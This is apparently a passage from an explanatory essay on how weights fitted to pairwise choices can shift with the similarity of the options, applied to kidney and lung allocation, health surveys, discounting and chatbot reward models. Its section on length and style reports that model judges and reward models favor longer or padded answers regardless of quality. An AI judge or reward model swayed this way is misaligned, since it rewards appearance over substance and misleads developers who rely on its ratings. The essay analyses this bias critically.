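A researcher who doubts one of P17's answers can ask P17 about it. AI developers usually collect many answers instead, fit a model to them, and apply it to options nobody has compared. Boerstler and colleagues list examples from self-driving cars, Covid-19 triage and kidney exchanges, and companies that build chatbots use the method on a far larger scale. If a feature's weight depends on how similar the options are, a model with one weight per feature will be wrong about some pairs.

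### Fitting weights to answers

The computer starts from a guess at the weights and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how probable each of the person's answers would be. It multiplies these probabilities together to get the probability of the whole set of answers, then keeps adjusting the weights until it can't make that probability any higher. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. Suppose someone answers 100 questions like Pair 1, in which B has waited four years longer and the patients are otherwise the same, and chooses B 65 times. A weight of 0.05 a year would give B a 55% chance, and a weight of 0.30 would give B 77%. The best fit is about 0.15, which gives B 65%. When several features vary, the computer adjusts all the weights together.

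Chatbot answers are too varied to describe with a short list of features. Developers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, which takes a question and one answer and produces a single number, the reward. The chance that people prefer one answer to another is again the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high rewards. Nobody sets a weight for length or politeness, but one can measure how much the reward rises as an answer gets longer. An answer's reward doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with, so reward models of this kind are value-based.

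### What a shift does to the fitted weights

Suppose a person uses the weights from the first section (0.10 for a life-year, 0.50 for a dependant and 0.15 for a year of waiting) for patients who differ a lot, as in Pair 2. When the patients match on most features, some or all of these weights double. Earlier examples instead lowered a weight in dissimilar pairs, but the idea is the same. A developer who shows this person only closely matched pairs will learn the doubled weights. The table applies the resulting models to Pair 2, first with the original four-year gap in waiting and then with a seven-year gap.

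| | The person | Model if every weight doubled | Model if only waiting doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a life-year, a dependant and a year of waiting | 0.10, 0.50, 0.15 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Life-years that make up for a year of waiting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Pair 2, four-year gap | A leads by 1.4 | A leads by 2.8 | A leads by 0.8 |
| A's chance | 80% | 94% | 69% |
| Pair 2, seven-year gap | A leads by 0.95 | A leads by 1.9 | B leads by 0.1 |
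| A's chance | 72% | 87% | 48% |

If every weight doubles, the trade-off rates stay the same and the model puts the same patient ahead as the person would in every pair, but its confidence is too high. This does no harm in a hospital that always follows the higher score. Another hospital, though, might send every case to a committee unless the model gives one patient at least a 90% chance of being chosen. The committee should see Pair 2, because the person would choose A only 80% of the time, but it won't, because the model puts that chance at 94%.

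If only the weight on waiting time doubles, the model can choose the wrong patient. With the seven-year gap, the model values B's longer wait at 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 and A's advantages at 2.0, so B gets the kidney. The person values the same wait at 1.05, which leaves A ahead by 0.95. More answers about matched pairs would make the developer more confident in the wrong weight.

Showing both kinds of pair doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the questions are like Pair 1 and half are like Pair 3, where A's 15 extra life-years and B's three extra dependants balance. In half of the questions like Pair 3, A and B swap these advantages so that the advantages don't distort the fit. The person chooses B 77% of the time in pairs like Pair 1 and 65% in pairs like Pair 3. The best single weight for waiting is about 0.22, which predicts 71% for both, so the model is slightly wrong about each kind.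 A different mixture of questions would produce a different weight.

### Letting a computer choose the questions

Answering questions takes time, so developers often use active learning, in which a computer picks each question based on the previous answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such methods with picking questions at random. One method asks about the pair closest to the fitted model's decision boundary, where the two patients' scores are nearly equal. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of a range of plausible models and asks the question whose answer should narrow that range the most. Both methods avoid easy questions, since there's little point in asking whether someone prefers A when every plausible set of weights puts A far ahead.

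Two patients can have nearly equal scores either because they are almost identical or because large advantages on each side cancel out. If weights shift with similarity, the weights the computer learns may depend on which kind of pair it picks. The first method can drift towards almost identical patients, since small gaps can only produce a small lead. The Bayesian method should tend to pick pairs with large gaps that cancel. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a year of waiting is worth 0.15 or 0.30. If B has waited one year longer and nothing else differs, B's chance of being chosen is 54% with the lower weight and 57% with the higher one, so one answer reveals very little. In the seven-year version of Pair 2, the chances are 28% and 52%, so one answer reveals much more. For the person in the table, the first method might therefore settle near 0.30 and the Bayesian method near 0.15.

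Keswani and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people whose weights they knew. Each simulated person answered five to 50 questions about options with three to 15 features, and the researchers checked the fitted model on 1,000 new pairs. When noise mainly affected close calls, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it had a clear advantage only if the variation was small. It also did little better than random questioning when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the model assumed fixed weights.

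Of these cases, the one with varying weights comes closest to a weight shift. But the weights varied at random around an average, so the resulting errors tend to cancel over many questions. Errors that depend on similarity wouldn't cancel if the computer kept asking about the same kind of pair.

An AI system can learn weights from options that are more alike than the ones in the choices it later has to predict. To recommend news articles, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, had a language model list ten features an article might have, such as being about science. A Bayesian method then chose which imaginary articles to compare. Each had two of the ten features, so any two articles matched on at least six. The researchers tested the fitted weights on choices between real *New York Times* articles, which can differ in many more ways.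 The weights predicted these choices better than a language model that had only the record of the questions and answers. If weights are larger when options match on most features, the system would have overestimated the weights for real articles, but its predictions would suffer only if some weights grew more than others.

### The least steady answers

Another drawback of close calls is that people change their answers to them most often, as Boerstler and colleagues found in two studies. But a model needs these answers to find the point at which a person switches from one patient to the other.

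The studies asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, three of them easy and three meant to be hard. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make these pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed answers from the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who had given at least 300 answers. These people gave their own usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that actually divided opinion, they departed from it 10% to 14% of the time, though the abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

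To see whether the unsteady answers were close calls, the researchers fitted weights to each person's answers and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were for that person. On the hard pairs in the second study, people were steadier when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43), as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Part of the correlation comes from the fitting method, though, because the fit included the repeated pairs, and when someone keeps switching between A and B, the fitted scores for those two patients move closer together.

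People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the pair that matches Comparison 3 in the interviews, they spent 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste doesn't seem to be why their answers varied.

The number of features on which the patients differed seemed to matter less. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time. This result is not strong evidence against equal attentional dilution, which would make choices noisier as the number of differences grows. One of those patients had the advantage on four of the five features, so the choice would have stayed easy even if every weight had fallen by half.

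Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The researchers also simulated people who applied one strict order of priorities without mistakes, and the models of their sessions agreed on 89%. They take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. A weight shift could contribute to the gap, because each session used different random pairs, but so could ordinary noise, which the simulated people didn't have.

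These data would be of little use for studying matched patients in any case. In the second study, the researchers drew every feature at random for 46 of the 60 pairs in a session. If all values were equally likely, only about one such pair in a thousand would differ in waiting time and match on the other four features. A person who completed all ten sessions would probably never see one. The fitted weights therefore describe how people choose between patients who differ in several ways. If a hospital used them only to break ties between similar patients, it would be applying them to a kind of choice that participants rarely faced.

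A researcher could still use the same data to test whether weights fall as patients become less alike, by adding a term to the regression that multiplies the gap in waiting time by the total size of the other gaps. If the term's coefficient had the opposite sign to the weight of waiting time, waiting time would count for less between dissimilar patients. The regression would need similar terms for the other features, because noise that grows with dissimilarity would make all the weights seem to fall together.

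### A model closer to how people decide

Cousins and colleagues fitted a two-stage model to the same answers. In the first stage, an editing rule turns each of a patient's features into a number. The rule might count only whether a patient has any dependants, for example, or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. The second stage combines these numbers and compares the two patients. The rule for one feature may also depend on another feature of the same patient. In the model fitted to one participant in the first study, life-years mattered only for patients without dependants. This model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

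In both studies, the two-stage model correctly predicted an average of 90% of the choices not used to fit it. Logistic regression with fixed weights averaged 90% in the first study and 89% in the second. The editing rules therefore hardly improved the predictions, though they made the model easier to understand. They helped more with simulated people who used thresholds and similar shortcuts, for whom the two-stage model averaged 89% and logistic regression 85%.

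The researchers also tried neural networks and random forests, which can let the weight of one feature depend on the gaps in the others. These predicted 89% and 86% of the choices in the first study, and 86% and 85% in the second. If large weight shifts were common among random pairs, these models might be expected to do better than fixed weights. But they also need more data, and matched pairs were as rare in the test data as in the data used for fitting. Accuracy is also not very sensitive to weight shifts. If a four-year wait became worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the predicted choice would change only when the other features favored the other patient by between 0.6 and 1.2.

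More data wouldn't help the two-stage model to represent what P17 described. Its structure follows from axioms, the first three of which are these:

- Complementarity: the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- Weak transitivity: the chance that A beats C can be calculated from the chances that A beats B and that B beats C.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient whom the first would beat with exactly that probability.

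Cousins and colleagues prove from these assumptions that each patient must have a single value, and that the chance of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their values.

Complementarity alone would allow any weight shift, as long as the patients can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof gives every patient a different power of two as a score, such as 2, 4 or 8, so that the difference between two scores identifies the pair. For example, only the patients with scores of 8 and 2 differ by 6. The second stage can then look up the right choice for each difference in a list, however strange those choices are. These scores are just labels, and a higher one doesn't mean a stronger claim to the kidney. Adding weak transitivity and codomain span turns the scores into values.

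To see why this excludes a weight shift, suppose four years of waiting are worth 0.6 in a choice between two patients who would both gain ten life-years, and also between two who would both gain 25. In the two-stage model, those four years must then add 0.6 to the value of either kind of patient, even when one kind competes with the other. The model can let the weight of waiting depend on a patient's own life-years, but it can't reduce the 0.6 to 0.2 for this mixed pair without also reducing it for one of the matched pairs.

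Like any value-based model, this one rules out circular preferences. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices sometimes violate transitivity. They see their axioms as describing the process people would ideally follow, and ask whether a system that excludes such violations matches how people decide or how they ideally would. For a weight shift, the answer depends on whether the person would defend the shift after thinking about it.

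### Models whose weights depend on the pair

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) describes a model that compares two options using only the t features on which they differ most. The model adds up these features with fixed weights and applies the logistic function. The researcher chooses t by trying several values on separate data. If t equals the total number of features, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

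Suppose t is 1 and gaps are measured by what they are worth. In Pair 1, waiting is the only difference, so it counts in full. In Pair 2, the gap in life-years is worth the most, so waiting drops out. As P17 said, whether waiting counts depends on the gaps in the other features, but here its weight falls all the way to zero. If t is 2, waiting keeps its full weight in Pair 2 and dependants drop out instead. This only makes sense if the features have comparable units, because a gap of four years would look 12 times larger in months.

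Bower and Balzano assume that people have one true ranking based on all the features and that comparing two options at a time distorts it. P17 might disagree, because they gave the similarity of the patients as a reason. But the assumption has a practical advantage. A model whose weights depend on the pair can produce circular preferences, which would leave a hospital unable to rank its patients. Under Bower and Balzano's assumption, the hospital could still rank them using all the features.

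Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of which U.S. legislative districts look more compact. They fitted it to 5,150 answers about 94 pairs of districts, with 27 features for each district, and compared the resulting ranking with people's rankings of larger sets of districts. The model's ranking was closer to people's rankings than one based on fixed weights in six of seven test sets. In one of these six, the average correlation was 0.48 for the model and 0.20 for fixed weights, and in another it was 0.42 and 0.06. In the seventh set, the model did worse than fixed weights, with 0.14 compared with 0.20.

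These results are encouraging, but they have other possible explanations. The model had to learn 27 weights from only 94 pairs, so ignoring some features may have helped simply by keeping it from fitting chance patterns. People's choices violated strong transitivity in 17 of 48 sets of three districts but moderate transitivity in only three, a pattern we would also expect from variable noise. The model showed no improvement in a second test, where people compared photographs of shoes for qualities such as comfort.

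Other models make weights depend on the options in ways that don't match P17's description. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) makes weights depend on the options' average. In its example, higher average prices make a restaurant's wine selection more important and quick service less so. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, object that such a model assigns the same weights to any sets of options with the same average. Two patients who would each gain 15 life-years have the same average as two who would gain five and 25, so a year of waiting would have the same weight in both pairs.

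The simpler version of Li and Zhao's own model adds up a separate contribution to the weights from each option. This sum can't represent a pure effect of distance either. If waiting has the same weight in every matched pair, whatever the two patients' life-years, every patient must contribute the same amount, so the weight never changes. The model also has a separate term for comparisons between options, and another version uses neural networks. Either could represent a weight shift, but the shift would be harder to find in the fitted model.

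*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) describes a more general method that fits a function of both options together instead of subtracting one option's value from the other's. Such a function can represent a weight shift, and it can also include facts about the occasion, such as the type of court on which two tennis players meet. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) also describes a method in which a feature's importance depends on the situation. People judge in which of two situations a particular feature is better respected, and the method uses their answers to learn how the situation affects that feature's importance. This is different from an effect of the distance between two options.

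### Length and style in chatbot feedback

A version of P17's idea also arises in chatbot development. Both people and *model judges* (language models that evaluate answers) often prefer longer answers. Length might carry the same weight in every comparison, or it might carry more weight when two answers are otherwise equally good.

Model judges generally prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But longer answers can also be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers of different quality for people to compare, and the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Twelve people later judged pairs again, with the answers rewritten to reverse which was longer, but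 the paper warns that the rewriting may also have changed their quality.

Answers that people rated as tied come closer to matched pairs. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that people had rated equally good but that differed in length by at least five tokens (words or parts of words). All the model judges favored the longer answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called a comparison a tie and the model judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with a range from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

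A fixed weight can explain both such results and why waiting time decided Pair 1 but not Pair 2. If the longer answer always gets a bonus of 0.8, it wins 69% of the time against an equally good answer, but only 23% of the time against one that is better by 2.

Experiments that add filler to an answer come even closer to Pair 1, because they change its length but not its content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three model judges preferred the padded version of an answer, while Claude slightly preferred the original. Length alone can therefore influence some judges, but this result doesn't show whether the same padding would have more or less weight between answers that also differed in other ways.

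A small difference can also seem more important when a judge compares two answers than when it rates each one separately. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes a judge of recorded speech whose ratings hardly changed when a second of silence was added to each end of a recording. When the judge compared the two versions, it chose the one with added silence only about 7% of the time. This could mean that silence gains weight when everything else matches. But if the judge's choices contain very little noise, even a tiny fixed weight would decide the comparison, and the ratings may be too coarse to show it.

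In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini rated the two answers in each pair an average of only 0.19 points out of ten apart. When it had to choose between them, it picked a winner, but often a different one when the researchers repeated the question. Constant noise around nearly equal values would produce the same pattern.

The preference for length varies in strength. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model chose the longest of five answers for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Even a modest preference may matter if it favors the wrong answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to medical questions were usually longer, and that the chatbots people preferred tended to do worse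 on accuracy and harmlessness.

Developers usually correct for length by giving it a single weight. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides an answer's reward into two parts:

reward = quality + ρ × length

Including the length term when training the reward model is meant to keep length bias out of the quality term. The value of ρ is the same for every pair.

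Public rankings of chatbots use a similar correction. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the ranking site Chatbot Arena, added length and formatting, such as the number of headings and lists, to its Bradley-Terry regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 uses the relative difference in length, so 100 extra words count for more when the answers are short. The effect of a given difference in length therefore depends on how long the answers are, but not on how similar they are in quality.

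If length carried more weight between answers of similar quality, a single correction for it would be too small for close pairs and too large for the others. *AudioJudge* argues that the bias mainly affects close pairs but hardly changes the ranking of the systems under test, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favor particular systems. This argument is weaker for chatbots at the top of a ranking, whose answers may often be close in quality. It also doesn't help a developer who uses a reward model to choose among several good answers to the same question.

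Removing the effect of length altogether could also be a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it gives more detail or evidence. Corrections also don't always work as intended. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), adjusting the rewards raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model that its developers had already trained to avoid length bias.

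A researcher could test whether the weight itself shifts by using the same method as with Pairs 1 and 3. In one set of pairs, the two answers would differ only in length and accuracy. In the other set, one answer would also be clearer and the other more complete, by amounts that the judge considers equal. The researcher would then measure, in each set, how much extra accuracy makes up for 100 fewer words. This would take hundreds or thousands of choices, which a model judge can provide more easily than people can. The result would apply only to that judge, though, and the people whose preferences the chatbot should learn might weigh length differently.

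## What does the shift mean for weights used in public policy?

Policymakers often publish their weights and argue over them, while chatbot developers rarely look at individual weights. In health policy, researchers usually estimate weights with a discrete choice experiment, a survey that shows people two or more options described by the same features and asks which they prefer. The researchers then fit a logit model to the answers, as a chatbot developer would.

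Health economists use these surveys to put a value on states of health. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health by five features (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each with five levels from no problems to the most severe. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) had Dutch adults choose between two such states at a time. In the fitted model, the most severe anxiety or depression lowers the value of a health state by 3.90, and the most severe mobility problems lower it by 2.43. Preventing the anxiety or depression is therefore worth about 1.6 times as much as preventing the mobility problems. An agency choosing between a psychiatric drug and a hip operation might rely on a ratio like this, so it matters whether the ratio depends on which health states the survey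 paired.

### Making the options match

Five features are a lot to compare at once, so survey designers often make the questions easier by holding some features equal within each one, a technique called level overlap. *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* describes people who choose by one dominant feature. Overlap helps here too, because these people have to consider the other features whenever that feature is the same for both options. But overlap also creates the situation P17 described. If features gain weight when the other features match, a design meant to make the survey easier could change its results.

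Jonker and colleagues randomly assigned 3,320 people to five versions of their survey, each with 21 pairs of health states. Some versions had no overlap, and others held three of the five features equal in every pair. The layout also varied, with one using darker shades of purple for worse problems and another highlighting the features that differed.

| Features held equal | Layout | People who dropped out during the choices | Consistency of choices, compared with the first row |
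|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 13.7% | |
| None | Shades of purple | 9.8% | About the same |
| Three of five | Plain | 9.6% | 33% higher |
| Three of five | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 64% higher |
| Three of five | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 67% higher |

Consistency here is a number that multiplies every weight in the model, so raising it has the same effect as reducing the choice noise, s. If consistency rises by 33%, a lead of 1 acts like a lead of 1.33, and people choose the better health state 79% of the time instead of 73%.

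Less noise would explain this result, but so would an increase of a third in every weight. The simplest version of attentional dilution predicts a much bigger increase. If people divided a fixed amount of attention equally among the features that differ, each of two features would get 2.5 times as much as each of five. The predicted increase would be smaller if people were already concentrating on two of the five features, as they may have been. In a companion analysis, *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, Jonker estimated that people used about two features in the plain version without overlap, three with either overlap or color, and four with both.

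The main analysis assumed that trade-off rates were the same in all five versions. When Jonker and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that overlap had reduced the emphasis on the first feature in the list, mobility, and the last, anxiety or depression. So overlap changed some of the trade-off rates as well as the noise.

This is evidence that matching some features can affect the relative weights of others, but the effect has a more ordinary explanation than P17's. People tend to look most at the top and bottom of a list, and overlap makes them read the middle, because sometimes only the middle features differ. The layout also changed the weights, without making the options more alike. For example, the shades of purple widened the gap between slight and moderate problems. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's weights changed from one pair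 to the next.

Jonker and colleagues consider the more even spread of attention an improvement and recommend overlap as a standard design. That seems reasonable if the aim is careful answers. But a survey in which every pair matches on three features can't show whether its weights also apply to health states that differ on all five.

### A score for donor lungs

In the United States, weights help decide who gets a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, used to sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. In 2023 it replaced these classes for lungs with a composite allocation score:

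score = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + …

Each rating runs from 0 to 1. OPTN (2022) explains that this common scale makes it possible to combine features as different as blood type and waiting time. The score is value-based because a patient's rating on each feature doesn't depend on who else is waiting.

OPTN ran a public exercise in 2020 to help choose the weights (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). Of the 196 people who took part, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Participants took eight minutes on average. OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare the features themselves instead of particular patients. For each of the 15 possible pairs of six features, participants said which feature should have more influence and rated how much more, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The method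 treats these ratings as ratios, so a 3 means three times the weight, and calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

The table compares the survey results with the weights implied by the policy of the time. An outside firm estimated those weights from records of how the network had ranked patients. The survey results give equal influence to each of six groups, including patients and hospital staff.

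| Feature | Existing policy | Survey (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% |
| Survival after the transplant | 3% | 19% |
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% |
| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 5% | 18% |
| Having donated an organ in the past | Not included | 11% |
| Being near the donor or easy to reach | 81% | 10% |

The groups disagreed about some of these. In a separate comparison of urgency with survival, members of the public gave urgency 36% of the weight and hospital professionals gave it 56%, compared with 67% in the existing formula.

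OPTN instructs people in these exercises to choose the more important feature "if all else is considered equal" (quoted in Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*). This is P17's condition. Respondents thus compare features for patients who match on everything else, but the score is used to rank patients who may differ on everything.

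If similarity between patients increased the weight of every feature by the same proportion, it would do no harm, because the weights always add up to 100%. An uneven increase would matter. For example, someone might want past donation to break ties between similar patients but count for little otherwise, and could reasonably rate it as important in the survey. The score would then give past donors their full 11 points in every comparison, enough to put a donor ahead of a non-donor with a ten-point lead on urgency.

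At least one participant thought of a feature as a tie-breaker, calling survival important, "but if that measure is equal then the sickest candidate should have priority". The questions could not record such a rule, and one comment can't show how many people had one in mind.

The lung committee considered more than the survey. According to OPTN (2020), it compared the survey results with existing policy and its own ratings, and staff explained how it could use exchange rates between features, which are the same as trade-off rates. The score initially gave placement efficiency, the feature in the table's last row, a weight of 10%, as the survey had suggested.

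That weight has since become controversial. Early studies found that the score led to more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), but lungs also traveled further. In November 2025 OPTN's board voted to change the score as an emergency measure. OPTN (2026) says it was responding to a directive about unfair allocation from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees it. The change raised the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and lowered all the other weights in proportion, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*.

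The change took effect in May 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which opposes it, points out that the medical experts on OPTN's lung committee had unanimously objected and that the board skipped the usual public comment beforehand. HRSA (2026) invited comments on a broader update until July 3. According to its *A Year in Review* (2026), HRSA has also told OPTN to pause related work on such scores until it corrects problems with allocation.

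Raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% cut the total of the other weights from 90% to 85%, so placement efficiency gained 59% relative to everything else. In an invented example, patient M has 60 of the 90 points for the other features and a rating of 0.2 for placement efficiency, while patient N has 56 points and a rating of 0.5. M leads by 62 to 61 under the old weights, but N leads by 60.4 to 59.7 under the new ones if their ratings stay the same. If a weight shift made a survey's estimate wrong by five points, it could change the order of patients in the same way.

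Such a change may also affect some regions more than others. A study of 3,917 candidates at 61 transplant centers found that donor lungs were less available in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South, according to RT Magazine. Patients with few donors nearby could lose more access to lungs when distance is given more weight.

### The range behind a weight

The 81% for distance in the table is partly due to the wide range of distances compared. The firm compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. Alcorn notes that with less extreme distances, proximity still counted for more than any other feature, but for far less than 81%. If every mile counted equally, limiting the comparison to 500 nautical miles would reduce the figure to about a third without changing the policy.

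Weights of this kind cover a feature's whole range, as Fischer explained, so people have to know the range before they can choose a weight. Decision analysts make the range explicit with swing weighting. A person imagines a patient with the worst value on every feature and picks the feature they would most like to raise to its best value. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person rates the other improvements relative to it.

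Von Nitzsch and Weber in 1993 and Fischer in 1995 found in experiments that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a year of waiting is worth 0.15 and a life-year 0.10, and that patients stand to gain between zero and 20 life-years. If waits run from zero to 15 years, the full range of waiting is worth 2.25 and that of life-years 2.00, so waiting should get 53% of the weight. If the longest wait is only five years, waiting should get 27%. Someone who still gave it 53% would seem to value a year of waiting at 4.5 life-years instead of 1.5.

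The narrower range of waiting times causes this, and would do so however much the patients differed on other features. A researcher could mistake it for a weight shift, because waiting seems to count for more when the patients are more alike.

OPTN came closer to swing weighting in a later exercise on kidneys. In that exercise, described in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022), 431 people compared short descriptions of patients, such as one who had waited 10 to 15 years and one who lived a short drive from the donor's hospital. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN revised the description of the nearby patient, asking people to assume that the kidney would need a very long flight to reach the other patient. Without that detail, some people might have pictured the other patient in the next town. Being nearby still ranked last of the eight features, and medical urgency ranked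 first.

Even with these descriptions, some people didn't treat everything else as equal. When asked to choose between a child and an adult whose new kidney should last unusually long, they commented that a child's kidney would probably last long too, though the question hadn't said so. The weight on being a child may therefore include some of the weight on survival, in which case the score would count survival twice.

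### Comparing policies instead of patients

OPTN is considering a similar score for hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest setting the weights by asking people which results they want from the whole system, rather than which patient should come first. They argue that asking about patients confuses the means with the ends. They showed people pairs of imaginary policies, each described by six results, and a computer chose each pair based on the previous answers. People could also reply that a pair was too close to call.

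The 26 people who finished came from academic communities and answered 17 to 74 questions each, about 40 on average. The table shows their average weights and the results of two policies in a simulation based on real transplant records from 2019. One is the existing policy, and the other is one that Zilberstein and colleagues trained a neural network to follow, using the average weights.

| Result | Average weight | Existing policy | New policy |
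|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
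| Miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

Measured by these weights, the new policy achieves 95% of what would be possible with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors, while the existing policy achieves 66%.

To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions about randomly chosen pairs. A person's fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% without the pairs that people found too close to call. The researchers also gave language models 13 people's earlier answers and written reasons. The models' predictions could have reflected weights that changed from pair to pair, but the best model predicted 79.2% of the answers, compared with 82.3% for fixed weights. That is a difference of only four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence against large shifts.

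The hypothetical policies in the survey could differ much more than the real choices. In one example from the survey, one policy keeps 53.5% of patients alive for a year on the list and the other keeps 67.4%. In the simulation, all the policies were within 0.3 points of each other on this measure. Real policies may therefore be nearly equal on the result with the second-largest weight. If that changes the other weights, the survey measured them using pairs unlike the real choices.

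This hardly affects the comparison with the existing policy, because the new one does better on everything except distance, which has very little weight. It could matter more in a choice between two good policies. The researchers also simulated a rule that always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years. That rule gained 10.21 life-years per donor, slightly more than their own policy, but only 60.8% of patients from disadvantaged communities got a transplant. The two policies scored 0.430 and 0.441, so the choice between them depends more on the exact weights.

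### Patience between unlike things

Governments often have to compare benefits that arrive at different times, such as a clinic next year and a flood barrier in ten years. They do this with a discount rate, the percentage of its value that a benefit loses for each year it is delayed. Laboratory experiments usually measure people's discount rates with outcomes that are otherwise identical, such as sums of money. Read and colleagues suggest that people may be more patient in everyday life than these experiments imply, because everyday options usually differ in many ways.

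A small difference in the discount rate can decide whether a long-term project seems worthwhile. Suppose an experiment with identical outcomes gives a rate of 6% a year. If delay counted for a third less between unlike outcomes, as it did among the American groups in the 2025 delay experiment, the rate would be about 4%. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth $174,000 today at 6% and $308,000 at 4%. A flood barrier that cost $250,000 and provided that benefit would seem worthwhile only at the lower rate.

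This calculation applies a result about chocolates and pens over two months to public works over 30 years, so it only illustrates how much a weight shift could matter. Many governments base their discount rates on interest rates or expected economic growth, and a weight shift wouldn't affect those. It would matter more to an agency that uses people's own patience to predict whether they will save for a pension or take a preventive medicine. The same concern applies to risk. People may ask for more extra pay to do a dangerous job in a survey where danger is the only difference between the jobs than they would if the jobs also differed in other ways.

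An agency also can't easily use both rates, because cost-benefit analysis gives each project one present value, whatever it is compared with. If the agency discounted a later clinic at 6% when comparing it with an earlier clinic, but at 4% when comparing it with a flood barrier, the later clinic would have two present values. Even if the lower rate correctly predicts people's choices, they might not defend it, since they may have just paid less attention to the delay.

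### What a careful survey can do

The most direct remedy is to deliberately vary how the options are matched. Half the questions could resemble Pair 1, with several features held equal, and half Pair 3, where the differences roughly cancel out. The researchers could then test for a shift with the same kind of regression terms as for the kidney answers. Each person should see both kinds of question in random order, so that the researchers don't confuse a change within one person with a difference between groups.

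This takes more answers, because a question with three features held equal provides information about only the other two. Jonker and colleagues expect steadier choices to make up for part of the loss. Each version of their survey collected over 11,000 answers, which should be enough to detect a moderate average shift. With only 21 answers per person, though, a researcher couldn't tell whose weights had shifted.

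Researchers can also choose pairs that resemble the real decisions. OPTN has years of records showing which patients competed for the same organ, so it could build questions from patients who were close together in the ranking. The weights would then come from comparisons in which they affect the outcome. But features often go together in real patients. If children usually also have good survival prospects, researchers need many more answers to separate the weight of age from the weight of survival. A survey based on today's patients would also need repeating when the waiting list changed.

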